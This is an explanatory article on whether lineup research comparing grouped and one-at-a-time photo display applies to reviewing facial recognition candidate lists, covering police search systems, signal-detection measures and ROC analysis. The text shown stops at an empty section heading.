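# Do lineup findings on grouped and one-at-a-time photo display apply to facial recognition candidate lists?

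## What does a reviewer see after a face search, and how does it resemble a police lineup?

Police use facial recognition mostly to identify unknown people. An investigator submits a picture of someone, and the software compares the face with a large collection of photographs and returns a list of the people who look most like it. A human reviewer, not the software, then decides whether any of the faces on the list belongs to the person in the picture.

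In a photographic lineup, a witness looks at a handful of faces and says whether the culprit is among them. Psychologists have spent some forty years testing whether witnesses should see those photographs together or one at a time, and the classic experiments found fewer false identifications with one at a time. That result may not apply to face-search screens. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), the one direct test on a simulated police candidate list, found the opposite. Reviewing a candidate list is also less like viewing a lineup than it appears.

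### From a frame of video to a list of faces

An investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, which may come from a CCTV camera, phone, dashcam, doorbell or social media, and sends it to a colleague trained in facial recognition, according to the UK government's *How the police use facial recognition* (2025). This picture is called the probe, and the database of known faces is called the gallery. For British forces, the gallery is usually the custody photographs in the Police National Database (PND).

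The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software's work into three steps. First, a detector finds the face, crops it and shrinks it, often to a square between 112 and 256 pixels wide, which is too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. Second, a neural network turns those pixels into a template, a string of numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people so that two pictures of the same person should give similar templates despite differences in light, pose or age. Third, a comparator measures how similar two templates are and produces a single number, the similarity score, which is higher when the templates are more alike.

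That number is easy to misread because developers choose their own scales, and no standard governs them. Scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 are common, but the National Academies also list 0 to 19,000 and 2 to 3. A score shown as "87%" can be mistaken for an 87% chance that the two people are the same. Low scores are also ambiguous, since a blurred photograph of the right person can score as badly as a sharp photograph of the wrong one.

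A passport gate uses this technology to check whether one live face matches one passport photograph. Somebody has to set the minimum score that opens the gate. Noyes and Hill give an example of the tradeoff in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*. When their example system is set to wrongly accept 10% of mismatched pairs, it wrongly rejects 13% of genuine ones. At a stricter setting that accepts only 0.1% of mismatched pairs, it rejects 53% of genuine ones.

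A police search is one-to-many. The software compares the probe's template with the templates in the gallery and returns the highest-scoring faces as a candidate list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the PND's software, describes two settings that shape this list. One is the number of faces to return, and the other is the threshold, the minimum score a face needs to be included.

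A search with a similarity threshold can return a short list or even an empty one. If there is no threshold, a search set to return fifty faces returns fifty whoever the probe shows, because some faces in any gallery are always the most similar. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a US government evaluation of search software, puts the false positive rate in this mode at 100%, because a probe of someone who isn't in the gallery still brings up candidates. Only the human reviewer can then decide that none of them match.

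The main reason to search without a threshold is that some photographs are bad. With good ones, a threshold loses relatively few correct matches. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images, and with no threshold the right photograph came first 3,510 times. At a strict threshold of 0.9, searches for people missing from the gallery returned nobody, but the right person appeared in only 91.9% of the searches that should have found them. Probe photographs from real cases are often much worse than those. The National Academies describe a heavily blurred photograph that nearly every algorithm failed to match in a search of 12 million mugshots. The two that succeeded ranked the true match 16th and 42nd. A list of fifty candidates would include the match in both cases, while a threshold high enough to keep strangers off the list would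 probably have excluded it.

The National Academies says thresholds are unusual in criminal investigations, but the PND has one. Police chiefs raised it after learning that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

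### What is on the screen

Italy's police system, SARI Enterprise, searches a gallery of more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, the most similar first, each with a similarity percentage. Naser and colleagues describe two layouts the operator can choose between, one showing eight faces at a time and the other showing four, one below another. Clicking on any face opens a second screen with that candidate and the probe side by side. The operator can repeat this as often as necessary and makes a final judgement only after going through all the candidates.

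SARI shows eight faces to a screen, so a list of fifty fills seven screens. Simultaneous display, the usual term for showing several photographs together, therefore presents the list on SARI in small groups rather than all at once. The click-through, available from either layout, shows one candidate at a time against the probe. An operator who uses it switches between grouped display and single comparison while working through the list.

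The PND has the same limit of 50. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025), about 16 million of its custody images are searchable, and the results appear as groups of images that matched the probe. The likeness is not always obvious to a human. The Commissioner warns that for a probe of an older, bald white man, the software may suggest a young Black woman with a full head of hair because the measurements of the two faces agree. Most searches produce no match or lead. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches on the PND in 2023–24 and got 57 matches or leads, about 1.5%. Some of the others may have failed because the image was poor or because a reviewer passed over the right face.

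South Wales Police used a much longer list, of 200 ranked faces per search, according to a Cardiff University team that evaluated the force's AFR Identify system in 2017 and 2018. Operators could raise or lower the minimum score, and they checked possible matches side by side with the probe. A typical request took about an hour. Of the possible matches that operators confirmed under the newer of two algorithms, 60% had ranked first and 90% in the top ten. Under the older algorithm, one match had ranked 197th. The newer algorithm's results might support using short lists, but the matches were checked only by the operators' own judgment, a weakness that Noyes and Hill point out, and people who expect the answer near the top may well look hardest there.

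A search system can also let the user choose the list length. The FBI system described in GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), an audit for the US Congress, returned from 2 to 50 candidates.

On all these systems the reviewer does face matching, which means comparing images that are both in view, so the task doesn't require remembering a face. In Britain more than one officer typically looks at the results, for instance the facial recognition officer and the investigator. Police Scotland treats a match as intelligence to develop further, not as a formal identification.

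A longer candidate list gives even a careful reviewer more chances to accept a wrong face. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a non-matching face only 1% of the time, the National Academies calculate that the chance of at least one mistake over fifty such faces is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^50, or about 40%. This assumes that every face carries the same risk and that each judgement is independent. Neither assumption quite holds for a ranked list, where the closest lookalikes are concentrated near the top. The calculation still shows that error rates per face and per list can differ greatly, so any error rate in this field needs to be labelled as one or the other.

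### The six-photo lineup

Lineup experiments have typically used six to ten photographs. In a standard six-photo lineup, one photo shows the suspect and the other five show fillers, people the police know are innocent of the crime and who resemble the suspect or fit the witness's description. The lineup is called target-present if the suspect is the culprit and target-absent if he is not. In a target-absent lineup, the correct answer is to pick nobody.

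In the simultaneous version, the witness sees all six pictures at once, commonly in two rows of three, and either picks one or says that the culprit isn't there. In the sequential version, the witness sees one picture at a time and says yes or no to each before seeing the next. Strict versions add a stopping rule that ends the procedure at the first "yes", so the witness doesn't see the remaining pictures. SARI's operators, by contrast, can return to any face and are supposed to see the whole list before they decide.

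A lineup witness has no probe image to compare with the faces, only a memory, perhaps of a brief, frightening event weeks earlier. If the witness picks a filler, the error is immediately recognisable and the filler is not prosecuted. A candidate list lacks this protection because the police might question anyone on it.

### Better judgement or just more caution?

Researchers score both tasks in the same basic way. A hit means picking the wanted person from a target-present list, and a false alarm means picking anyone from a target-absent one. Picking the wrong face from a target-present list is also an error, but experimenters usually count it separately. In an example with invented counts, three reviewers each work through 100 target-present and 100 target-absent lists.

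| Reviewer | Hits, out of 100 target-present lists | False alarms, out of 100 target-absent lists | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 0.78 |
| B | 40 | 15 | 0.78 |
| C | 60 | 15 | 1.29 |

Reviewer B makes half as many false alarms as A but also finds fewer of the people who are there, most likely because B requires a stronger resemblance before saying yes. That required strength is called the decision criterion. Moving the cut-off score at a passport gate involves the same trade-off. Reviewer C finds as many of the people who are there as A does, with as few false alarms as B. C can tell the wanted person from other people more reliably than either of them, an ability called discriminability.

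The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of discriminability. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal bell curve, in standard deviations. For A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is 0.78 (calculated before rounding). B has the same d′. The formula best suits yes-or-no judgements. Choosing among several faces requires more elaborate models, but the same logic applies. Researchers often plot discriminability as a ROC curve, with false alarms on the horizontal axis, hits on the vertical axis, and one point for each setting of the criterion. A and B are on the same curve, and C is on a higher one.

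A new screen layout could turn A into B or A into C. Both changes halve the false alarms, so readers can't distinguish them in a study that reports only false alarms. The difference matters because a police force that wants more caution could get it without changing the layout, by telling its reviewers to be stricter.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per list or per face. Reviewer B made 15 wrong picks in 100 lists, a rate of 15% per list. The rate per face would be 0.3% if each list held fifty faces (5,000 in total) and 2.5% if each held six (600 in total).

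### Where the two tasks differ

Lineup findings may not apply to candidate lists because the two differ in several ways, including how people are chosen. Police usually have some reason to suspect the suspect in a lineup before the witness sees any photographs. Software selects the people on a candidate list for their similarity to the probe, and that similarity may be the only thing connecting any of them to the crime.

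| | Six-photo lineup | Face-search candidate list |
|---|---|---|
| What the person compares each face with | A memory of the culprit | The probe, available on screen |
| Known-innocent photographs | Five fillers | None |
| Number of faces | Six | Often dozens: 50 on SARI, 200 in South Wales |
| Possible suspects | One | Everyone on the list |
| Order of the faces | Random, or at least no guide to who is guilty | Ranked, most similar first |

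## What did the lineup experiments find about showing photographs together or one at a time?

The psychologists R. C. L. Lindsay and Gary Wells introduced the sequential lineup, which shows photographs one at a time, in a 1985 experiment that compared it with the usual array. Participants in experiments like theirs watch a staged crime, often on video, and later try to pick out the culprit. Some see a target-present lineup, which includes the culprit, and the rest see a target-absent one, in which an innocent suspect takes the culprit's place. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018) reports that when Lindsay and Wells showed the photographs together, 57% of witnesses picked the culprit from target-present lineups and 42% picked the innocent suspect from target-absent ones. With one photograph at a time, picks of the culprit fell only to 50%, but picks of the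 innocent suspect fell to 17%.

The classic lineup experiments found that showing photographs together produced more false positives than showing them one at a time, the opposite of what Naser and colleagues found with a facial recognition candidate list.

In lineup research, a false alarm usually means picking the innocent suspect, because he is the only person in a target-absent lineup who could get into trouble if a witness picked him. Researchers count filler picks separately. If 6% of witnesses pick the innocent suspect and 30% pick a filler, the false-alarm rate is 6%, even though 36% chose a wrong face. If the experimenters haven't designated an innocent suspect, they divide the overall rate of wrong picks by the number of photographs.

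Other laboratories got similar results for the next two decades. *Sequential Lineup Presentation*, a review of the early work, gives results from two analyses that pooled separate studies. Lindsay and Turtle (1999), with 2,753 participants, found false positives of 45% with simultaneous display and 20% with sequential display. Correct identifications also fell, from 53% to 42%. In a 2001 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues, false positives fell from 51% to 28%.

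Steblay, Jennifer Dysart and Wells did a larger meta-analysis in 2011, covering 72 tests and 13,143 participants. The most useful were the 27 tests in which researchers tried both formats with the culprit present and with the culprit absent. In those tests, sequential display reduced correct identifications by 8 percentage points and errors in culprit-absent lineups, including filler picks, by 22 points. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, cited figures from the same meta-analysis that leave out filler picks. Correct identifications fell from 52% to 44%, and picks of the innocent suspect fell from 28% to 15%.

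Some police forces adopted sequential lineups in response to these findings. The International Association of Chiefs of Police encouraged their use in 2006, and a 2013 survey of US law enforcement agencies found that 30% had changed their policies and retrained officers to use them, either instead of simultaneous lineups or as an option. Canada and the United Kingdom also adopted versions of the sequential lineup.

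### The trouble with the ratio

The case for sequential lineups rested on the diagnosticity ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. In the 1985 experiment, it was 1.36 for simultaneous display and 2.94 for sequential display. If half of all suspects are guilty, the chance that an identified suspect is the culprit equals the ratio divided by the ratio plus one. That gives 58% for simultaneous lineups and 75% for sequential ones, which makes sequential lineups appear clearly better.

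But the ratio also goes up when people simply choose less often. Mickes and colleagues explain this with an invented blood test that scores patients from 0 to 100, where a doctor has to decide what score counts as positive. The table shows three possible cut-offs, with the ratios calculated from their figures.

| Score needed for a positive result | Sick patients who test positive | Healthy patients who test positive | Ratio |
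|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Above 50 | 63% | 16% | 3.9 |
| Above 70 | 43% | 4% | 10.8 |

Every row describes the same blood test. Raising the cut-off makes the ratio more than five times as large, but the test is no better at separating sick people from healthy ones, and at the highest cut-off the doctor misses more than half of the sick people. A lineup format that makes witnesses more cautious could raise the ratio in the same way.

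Wixted and Mickes give an example in which a police force would choose the worse procedure by comparing ratios of hits to false alarms. Procedure A has 80% hits and 5% false alarms, a ratio of 16. Procedure B has 60% hits and 2% false alarms, a ratio of 30, so it looks better. But if the force kept A and told witnesses to choose only if they were quite certain, A's rates would drop to 65% and 2%. A would then have the same false alarm rate as B and a higher hit rate, so switching to B would lose hits without reducing false alarms any further.

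None of this proves that caution explains the sequential results. By a rough check using the d′ formula, sequential display scored higher than simultaneous display, with 0.95 against 0.38 in the 1985 experiment and 0.89 against 0.63 for the 2011 averages. Caution alone shouldn't produce these differences.

In a fair six-person lineup, however, the innocent suspect doesn't stand out, so he should attract at most one pick in six, or about 17%, even if every witness picks somebody. The simultaneous rates of 42% and 28% are well above that, so witnesses must have been singling him out. In Lindsay and Wells's experiment, he closely resembled the culprit. The classic advantage of sequential display may therefore be partly an advantage with lookalikes. Discussions of face searches should give that possibility more attention than they do, because the software is designed to fill candidate lists with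 lookalikes.

### ROC curves point the other way

ROC curves avoid the problem with the ratio because they compare two formats across many levels of caution. To draw a curve, researchers ask every witness who picks someone how confident they are. Counting all the suspect picks gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Leaving out the least confident picks gives a second, lower pair, and so on until only the most confident picks remain. They then compare the areas under the two formats' curves, up to the highest false-alarm rate that both formats reached.

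The display with the better ratio can have the worse curve. In another invented example from Wixted and Mickes, sequential display has the better overall ratio, 8.0 compared with 7.3. But at a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, witnesses identify the culprit 34.6% of the time with simultaneous display and 30.4% with sequential display. A police force that can tolerate that false-alarm rate would catch more culprits by showing the photographs together and discounting the least confident picks.

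Mickes and colleagues were the first to apply this method to real lineup data. They ran three experiments and concluded that the sequential procedure appeared to be worse at separating guilty suspects from innocent ones. The difference was statistically significant in only one experiment, but the other two leaned the same way. Several other groups then found a significant advantage for simultaneous display, and by 2018, by Wixted and Mickes's count, every ROC comparison had either favoured it or leaned towards it. Wixted and Mickes are the method's main advocates, but the evidence did change, after 25 years in which researchers had mostly reported an advantage for sequential display.

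### What about the fillers?

Wells and others objected to this use of ROC curves, partly because the curves ignore filler picks. A witness who picks a filler counts the same as one who picks nobody, although the first has made a mistake and the second may have been right. Filler picks also carry some information, because when half the suspects in an experiment are guilty, a suspect whom the witness passed over for a filler is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

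Wixted and Mickes (2015) replied that ROC analysis measures discriminability for lineups, with or without fillers. They gave the practical reason in a later paper. Suppose one procedure has 80% hits and 5% false alarms, and another has 60% hits and 20% false alarms. Nobody would use the rate of filler picks to justify recommending the second procedure, because picking a filler doesn't send anyone to prison.

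That answer suits a police force choosing a lineup format, but not one designing a face-search screen, because a candidate list has no fillers. The lineup measure closest to a per-list false-alarm rate is the share of target-absent lineups in which the witness picks anyone. The 2011 meta-analysis found that this share was 22 percentage points lower with sequential display, and ROC curves based on suspect picks can't overturn that result.

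### Real witnesses and official advice

Experiments with staged crimes don't show whether real witnesses behave the same way. Field trials can test this, but in a real case nobody knows for certain whether the suspect is guilty. A suspect pick could therefore be a hit or a false alarm, and only filler picks are certain to be wrong.

Wells, Steblay and Dysart, who wrote the 2011 meta-analysis, also ran the best-known field trial, which they first described in *A Test of the Simultaneous vs. Sequential Lineup Methods*. In four police jurisdictions, they randomly assigned 494 eyewitnesses of actual crimes to view the photographs either together or one at a time. The lineups were double-blind, so the person running the lineup didn't know who the suspect was and couldn't give hints. According to *Sequential Lineup Procedure Shows Advantage over Simultaneous*, Palo Alto University's summary of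 the 2015 journal article, witnesses picked fewer fillers (people known to be innocent) with sequential display, but the differences were relatively small. Fewer filler picks are welcome, but they would also result if sequential display only made witnesses more cautious about picking anyone.

Other field data favoured simultaneous display. Wixted and Mickes cite two police studies, both co-written by Wixted, whose results agree with the ROC experiments. In one, experts rated the other evidence against suspects whom witnesses had identified, and their ratings favoured the simultaneous format. Each side of the dispute has therefore found some support in the field for its preferred format, but the two sides used different measures of success.

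During these years, official advice went from recommending sequential lineups to accepting either kind. In 2014 a committee of the US National Academies considered whether researchers should compare formats by the ratio or by ROC curves, and called ROC analysis "a positive and promising step with numerous advantages". The police chiefs' association dropped its preference for sequential lineups in September 2016, and its new model policy treats both formats as valid. In January 2017 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies that they could use either. In an appendix to its memo, the department added that, according to recent research, simultaneous procedures may produce more true identifications and fewer false ones.

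### The same memory can produce two different curves

Some critics of ROC analysis also objected that the curves for two identification procedures can differ even when witnesses have equally good memories. Lampinen (2016) and Smith and colleagues showed this in simulations. Wixted and Mickes accept that this can happen and say policymakers needn't care, because the procedure with the higher curve is better whatever the reason. But the reason matters when applying the finding to a different task, because an advantage that comes from the rules of a lineup will disappear when those rules change.

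Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, built separate mathematical models of the two formats to deal with this. In both models, how familiar a face feels to the witness varies along a bell curve. The culprit's face is more familiar on average than an innocent person's by an amount d, the underlying discriminability, which a better memory would increase. The witness will pick a face only if its familiarity exceeds a criterion c. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness finds the most familiar face and picks it if it exceeds c. In a sequential lineup with a stopping rule, the witness picks the first face that exceeds c.

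Take a fair target-absent lineup of n faces, and let Φ(c) be the chance that an innocent face falls below the criterion. With simultaneous display, the chance that the witness picks the innocent suspect is

(1/n) × (1 − Φ(c)ⁿ).

With sequential display it is

(1/n) × (1 − Φ(c)) × (1 + Φ(c) + Φ(c)² + … + Φ(c)ⁿ⁻¹).

The terms in the final bracket are the chances that the witness reaches the first position, the second, and so on, having said no to every earlier face. The second expression multiplies out to the first, so in these models two equally cautious witnesses are equally likely to pick the innocent suspect, whichever display each one sees.

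With six faces, d = 2 and c = 1.5, the models give a false-alarm rate of 5.7% for both formats, but a hit rate of 64% for simultaneous display and 59% for sequential display. The witnesses have the same memory and criterion in both formats. Sequential display loses some hits because a filler who looks familiar can end the procedure before the culprit's photograph comes up. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness still picks the culprit if the culprit looks more familiar than that filler. A ROC curve would show simultaneous display ahead, entirely because of the stopping rule. SARI's operators wouldn't lose hits this way because they go through the whole list before deciding.

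Kaesler and colleagues then fitted the models to three sets of data: 22 older studies, their own new online experiment, and eight studies published since 2011. The table gives the average estimates.

| Data | Participants | d, together | d, one at a time | c, together | c, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 older studies | 3,871 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.24 | 1.61 |
| New experiment | 589 | 1.83 | 1.89 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
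| Eight studies since 2011 | 6,453 | 1.23 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

None of the differences in d is statistically significant. The criterion was significantly stricter with sequential display in the older studies and in the new experiment, but in the eight recent studies it was the same with both displays. Nobody has a good explanation for why sequential display didn't make witnesses more cautious in those studies.

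In the raw data from the new experiment, 71% of witnesses who saw a target-present lineup picked the culprit with simultaneous display, and 58% did with sequential display. Among witnesses who saw a target-absent lineup, 57% picked somebody with simultaneous display and 43% with sequential display. Sequential display reduced correct picks by 13 percentage points and wrong picks by 14, which is consistent with a change in caution.

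Across all 36 comparisons, the average difference in d was 0.09 in favour of simultaneous display, which is close to zero. Individual comparisons varied a lot in both directions, and these tests could have missed a small real advantage. The lookalike question also arises among the 22 older studies, where the eight with a designated innocent suspect favoured sequential display by 0.23 and the 14 without one favoured simultaneous display by 0.09. That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), but it is in the direction that the classic experiments' high false-alarm rates would suggest.

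One exception comes from a UK procedure that is closer to candidate-list review than the American sequential lineup is. Witnesses watch short videos of nine people, one at a time. They must view the whole set twice and can return to anyone before deciding, so there is no stopping rule. Seale-Carlisle and colleagues (2019) tested which features of this procedure made witnesses less accurate. In one experiment, one-at-a-time presentation lowered underlying discriminability, but a later experiment in the same series didn't repeat the result. Kaesler and colleagues knew of no other study that had found a significant advantage for simultaneous display in underlying discriminability. They suggest that the extra faces may interfere with a witness's memory of the culprit, which would be less of a concern for a reviewer who has the probe on screen.

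### A 2024 experiment with neither pattern

Jones, Katzman and Kovera (2024), in *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers*, tested both formats while studying whether a Black suspect stands out when the fillers have more or less typically African features than he does. Witnesses picked the suspect more often when the fillers were mismatched (22%) than when they were matched (13%). The 600 participants, all White adults recruited online, watched a video of a man stealing an iPhone from a backpack. His face was visible for eight seconds. After a three-minute word puzzle, they tried to identify him from six photographs.

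When witnesses saw the photographs together, 30% correctly picked the culprit, compared with 19% when they saw them one at a time. Mistaken picks of the innocent suspect were nearly equal, at 11% and 9%. Correct picks fell more than mistaken picks with one-at-a-time display, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so the experiment can't establish that showing photographs together helped witnesses tell guilty suspects from innocent ones.

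This result doesn't fit the caution account very well either. Witnesses declined to pick anyone about equally often in the two formats, 46% of the time with simultaneous display and 43% with sequential. But they picked fillers more often when the photographs came one at a time, 43% of the time compared with 33%.

The experiment's design probably contributed to the gap between 30% and 19%. Jones and colleagues always put the suspect in fifth place and ended the sequential lineup at the first "yes". Witnesses had to reject four fillers before seeing him, and those who picked one of the four never saw him. Witnesses in the simultaneous condition could also answer "don't know", which counted as picking nobody, while those in the sequential condition had to say yes or no to each face. The gap therefore likely overstates the disadvantage of sequential display when the suspect could be anywhere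 in the order.

The comparison also changes if every wrong pick counts, as it would on a candidate list. In the target-absent lineups, 46% of witnesses picked somebody when the photographs were shown together, and 51% did when they were shown one at a time. The older experiments had instead found a large drop in such errors with one-at-a-time display.

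## Why would the display change anyone's decision?

A face looks the same alone or in a row of six, so the display can affect decisions only by changing how people use what they see. Grouped display may tempt people to pick whoever looks closest, make them willing to accept a weaker match, or help them notice which features are worth comparing. The order of the faces and the rule for when to stop looking can also change the results, even if people judge every face the same way. These explanations lead to different predictions for a candidate list.

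### Picking the closest face

In 1984 Gary Wells suggested that witnesses who see several photographs together tend to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, which he called a relative judgement. This goes wrong when the culprit is absent, because somebody in the lineup still looks most like him. In an absolute judgement, the witness compares each face only with their memory of the culprit and rejects any that isn't close enough. Lindsay and Wells designed the sequential lineup to encourage absolute judgements by making it harder to compare the photographs with each other.

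If reviewers make relative judgements, grouped display should produce more false alarms on candidate lists. The risk would be greatest in systems without a similarity threshold. A reviewer who relied only on relative judgement would pick someone from every list, so the false-alarm rate per list would be 100%.

Witnesses clearly don't rely on relative judgement alone. Ebbesen and Flowe, in *Simultaneous v. Sequential Lineups*, averaged the results of past experiments and found that witnesses picked nobody from about half of grouped lineups, both when the culprit was present and when he was absent. They also reinterpreted the best-known evidence for relative judgement, a 1993 experiment in which Wells removed the culprit's photograph from a lineup without replacing it. The argument was that witnesses who judged each face on its own should then have picked nobody, but many picked one of the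 remaining faces. Ebbesen and Flowe point out that two faces can both be close enough to a witness's memory to be picked. The witness picks the closer one, or the other if the closer one is missing. Even in that experiment, about a third of the witnesses who saw the reduced lineup picked nobody.

So witnesses who see the photographs together must also have some standard for how close a match has to be. Wixted and Mickes (2014) note in *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification* that Wells had already written that relative judgement could be seen as a response bias, "a bias to choose someone from the lineup". On that reading, the theory is about how willing witnesses are to choose, and it doesn't predict whether they will be better or worse at telling the culprit from other people.

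Comparing the faces may make little difference to how well witnesses tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, simulated witnesses who picked the face that best matched their memory, provided the match was strong enough, and others who also required it to beat the runner-up by a set margin. The ROC curves were almost identical, though the second group chose slightly less often.

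The software also does part of the comparing for the reviewer by ranking the candidates, with the face it scores as closest in first place. The reviewer still has to decide whether that face is close enough, which is the absolute judgement that sequential lineups were supposed to encourage.

### Holding out for a better match

Ebbesen and Flowe propose that people make the same kind of decision with both displays but set a stricter criterion when they see one face at a time. A witness who hasn't seen the remaining photographs may not choose a face yet in case a better match is still to come.

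One objection is that a stricter criterion should reduce hits as well as false alarms, while many early studies reported a drop only in false alarms. Ebbesen and Flowe answered it by simulating a six-photo grouped lineup in which the culprit's average was 1.5 standard deviations above the average filler. When they raised the criterion from 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations above the average filler, the share of target-absent lineups in which the witness picked anyone fell from 89% to 34%, but hits fell only from 60% to 44%. False alarms fell more because any of the six faces can cause one in a target-absent lineup, while only one face can produce a hit in a target-present lineup. A small experiment could easily miss the drop in hits. The pattern can reverse if the criterion is already very strict, because few false alarms are then left to prevent.

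This explanation predicts that showing a candidate list one face at a time would lead to fewer false alarms and somewhat fewer hits. But a reviewer has less reason than a witness to wait for a better match, because the highest-scoring faces come first and, on a system like SARI, the reviewer can go back to any of them. The effect could therefore be much smaller than in a lineup, or absent.

The criterion can also change during the list. Kellen and McAdoo (2022), in *Toward a more comprehensive modeling of sequential lineups*, describe a theory in which rejecting a face that looked quite familiar teaches people that wrong faces can look familiar, so they require the next face to look more familiar. In their example, a witness starts with a criterion of 0.65. Rejecting an innocent person raises it to 0.69, but mistakenly rejecting the culprit raises it to 0.81, because the culprit's face is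 more familiar. A ranked list starts with its closest lookalikes, so if reviewers learn this way, they should become stricter early on. Ebbesen and Flowe suggest that witnesses may also relax their criterion towards the end, as they run out of faces.

### Features that everyone shares

Neither of these accounts explains why grouped display would make people better at telling faces apart. Wixted and Mickes proposed diagnostic feature detection to explain this. When similar faces appear together, people can see which features the faces share, ignore those, and concentrate on the features that might distinguish the culprit.

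In their example, a witness sees a young white man with an oval face and small eyes rob a liquor store. The police look for young white men, so everyone in the lineup fits that description. Age and race therefore can't separate the culprit from the others, but face shape and eye size might.

Wixted and Mickes put numbers on this by adding up how familiar each feature feels. A feature the witness saw during the robbery contributes 1 on average, with a variance of 1.56. A feature the witness didn't see contributes 0, with a variance of 1. They measure discriminability with d_a, a version of d′ that allows the two groups to have different variances:

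d_a = (mean for guilty − mean for innocent) / √(average of the two variances).

| Features the witness uses | Innocent suspect: mean (variance) | Guilty suspect: mean (variance) | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, race, face shape and eyes | 2 (5.12) | 4 (6.24) | 0.84 |
| Face shape and eyes only | 0 (2.00) | 2 (3.12) | 1.25 |

The guilty suspect is ahead by 2 in both rows. Age and race add noise, but they don't change the difference because they add the same amount to everyone's average. Ignoring them raises discriminability by about half.

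A witness who sees the photographs one at a time can learn the same thing, but more slowly, so the theory predicts that discriminability will improve during a sequential lineup. Wixted and Mickes cite an experiment by Gronlund and colleagues that supports this. Witnesses did about as well as people shown a single photograph when the suspect came second, and as well as people shown all six together when the suspect came fifth. Kellen and McAdoo list two more recent experiments that agree, but warn that the result can depend on what the researchers assume about the criterion. If their model doesn't allow the criterion to change from face to face, a change in strictness may look like a change in discriminability.

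Newer evidence goes against the prediction. *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection* (Mayer, Bell and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment with grouped lineups and another with one-at-a-time lineups, each with more than 2,500 participants. Each suspect appeared in one of six positions, chosen at random. The researchers estimated detection of the culprit separately from guessing, and detection didn't differ significantly by position with either display. The one-at-a-time analysis isn't decisive, because it left out the roughly 40% of lineups in which the witness said yes to more than one face. Still, a theory that predicts steady improvement across positions should have found more support in such a large sample.

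The benefit of grouped display is better supported than this explanation for it. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, a recent review, reports that every significant difference in discriminability has favoured showing the photographs together, although some of that advantage may come from the stopping rule.

Diagnostic feature detection theory predicts that grouped display will help with a candidate list if the faces share features that don't identify anyone. A reviewer who sees eight men with heavy eyebrows might realise that the eyebrows don't help identify the culprit. But Kaesler and colleagues point out that the theory predicts no strong advantage for grouped display when an innocent suspect looks more like the culprit than the other faces do. The features that only he shares with the culprit make him stand out. A search of millions of photographs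 could easily return someone like this.

*Suspect-filler similarity* (2026) tested lineups in which everyone had some version of the culprit's distinctive feature. When the innocent suspect's version only fitted the description, witnesses did better if the fillers' versions were not too similar. When the innocent suspect's version was identical to the culprit's, the effect on discriminability reversed. The experiment varied the faces rather than the display, but it suggests that a feature that helps witnesses with one set of faces can mislead them with another.

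### The same reviewer with both displays

The two decision rules from Kaesler and colleagues also show what happens on a list of fifty faces if the display does not change the reviewer in any way.

This calculation uses the numbers from the earlier six-face example. The evidence from each face is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for non-matching faces and 2 for the true match. The reviewer accepts a face if its evidence exceeds a criterion of 1.5. The probability that a non-matching face falls below that criterion is Φ(1.5), or 0.933. If each face appeared alone, the reviewer would therefore accept 6.7% of non-matching faces and 69% of true matches.

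Whether the reviewer takes the strongest face above the criterion or stops at the first, a target-absent list of N faces produces no false alarm only if every face falls below 1.5. If the evidence from each face is independent, the per-list false-alarm rate in both cases is

1 − Φ(1.5)ᴺ.

That gives about 34% for 6 faces and 97% for 50. The display can affect which wrong person the reviewer picks, but not whether the reviewer picks one.

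The reviewer would need a criterion of about 2.4 to bring the rate for 50 faces back to 34%. At that criterion, the reviewer would wrongly accept only 0.8% of non-matching faces. The table shows the effect on hits.

| | 6 faces, criterion 1.5 | 50 faces, criterion 1.5 | 50 faces, criterion 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per target-absent list, either display | 34% | 97% | 34% |
| Hits, grouped display | 64% | 41% | 31% |
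| Hits, stopping rule, match in a random place | 59% | 20% | 28% |
| Hits, stopping rule, match in first place | 69% | 69% | 34% |

When a reviewer sees fifty faces in a grouped display and uses a criterion of 1.5, they pick the wrong person from more than half of the target-present lists, because one of the 49 others often looks more like the probe than the true match does. Raising the criterion to 2.4 reduces false alarms by 63 percentage points and hits by only 10. A reviewer working through a long list therefore needs to be much stricter than a lineup witness.

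By the same arithmetic, a change of display that nearly halves false alarms in a lineup could be almost useless on a list of fifty faces. The shift in caution that Kaesler and colleagues estimated for the older lineup studies, from 1.24 to 1.61, would cut the chance of a false alarm from 49% to 28% on a list of six faces, but only from 99.7% to 94% on a list of fifty. These figures assume that reviewers are equally strict with both lists. A real reviewer presumably becomes stricter when the list is long, and *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition* found that list length had a large effect on reviewers' performance.

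### When the first "yes" ends the search

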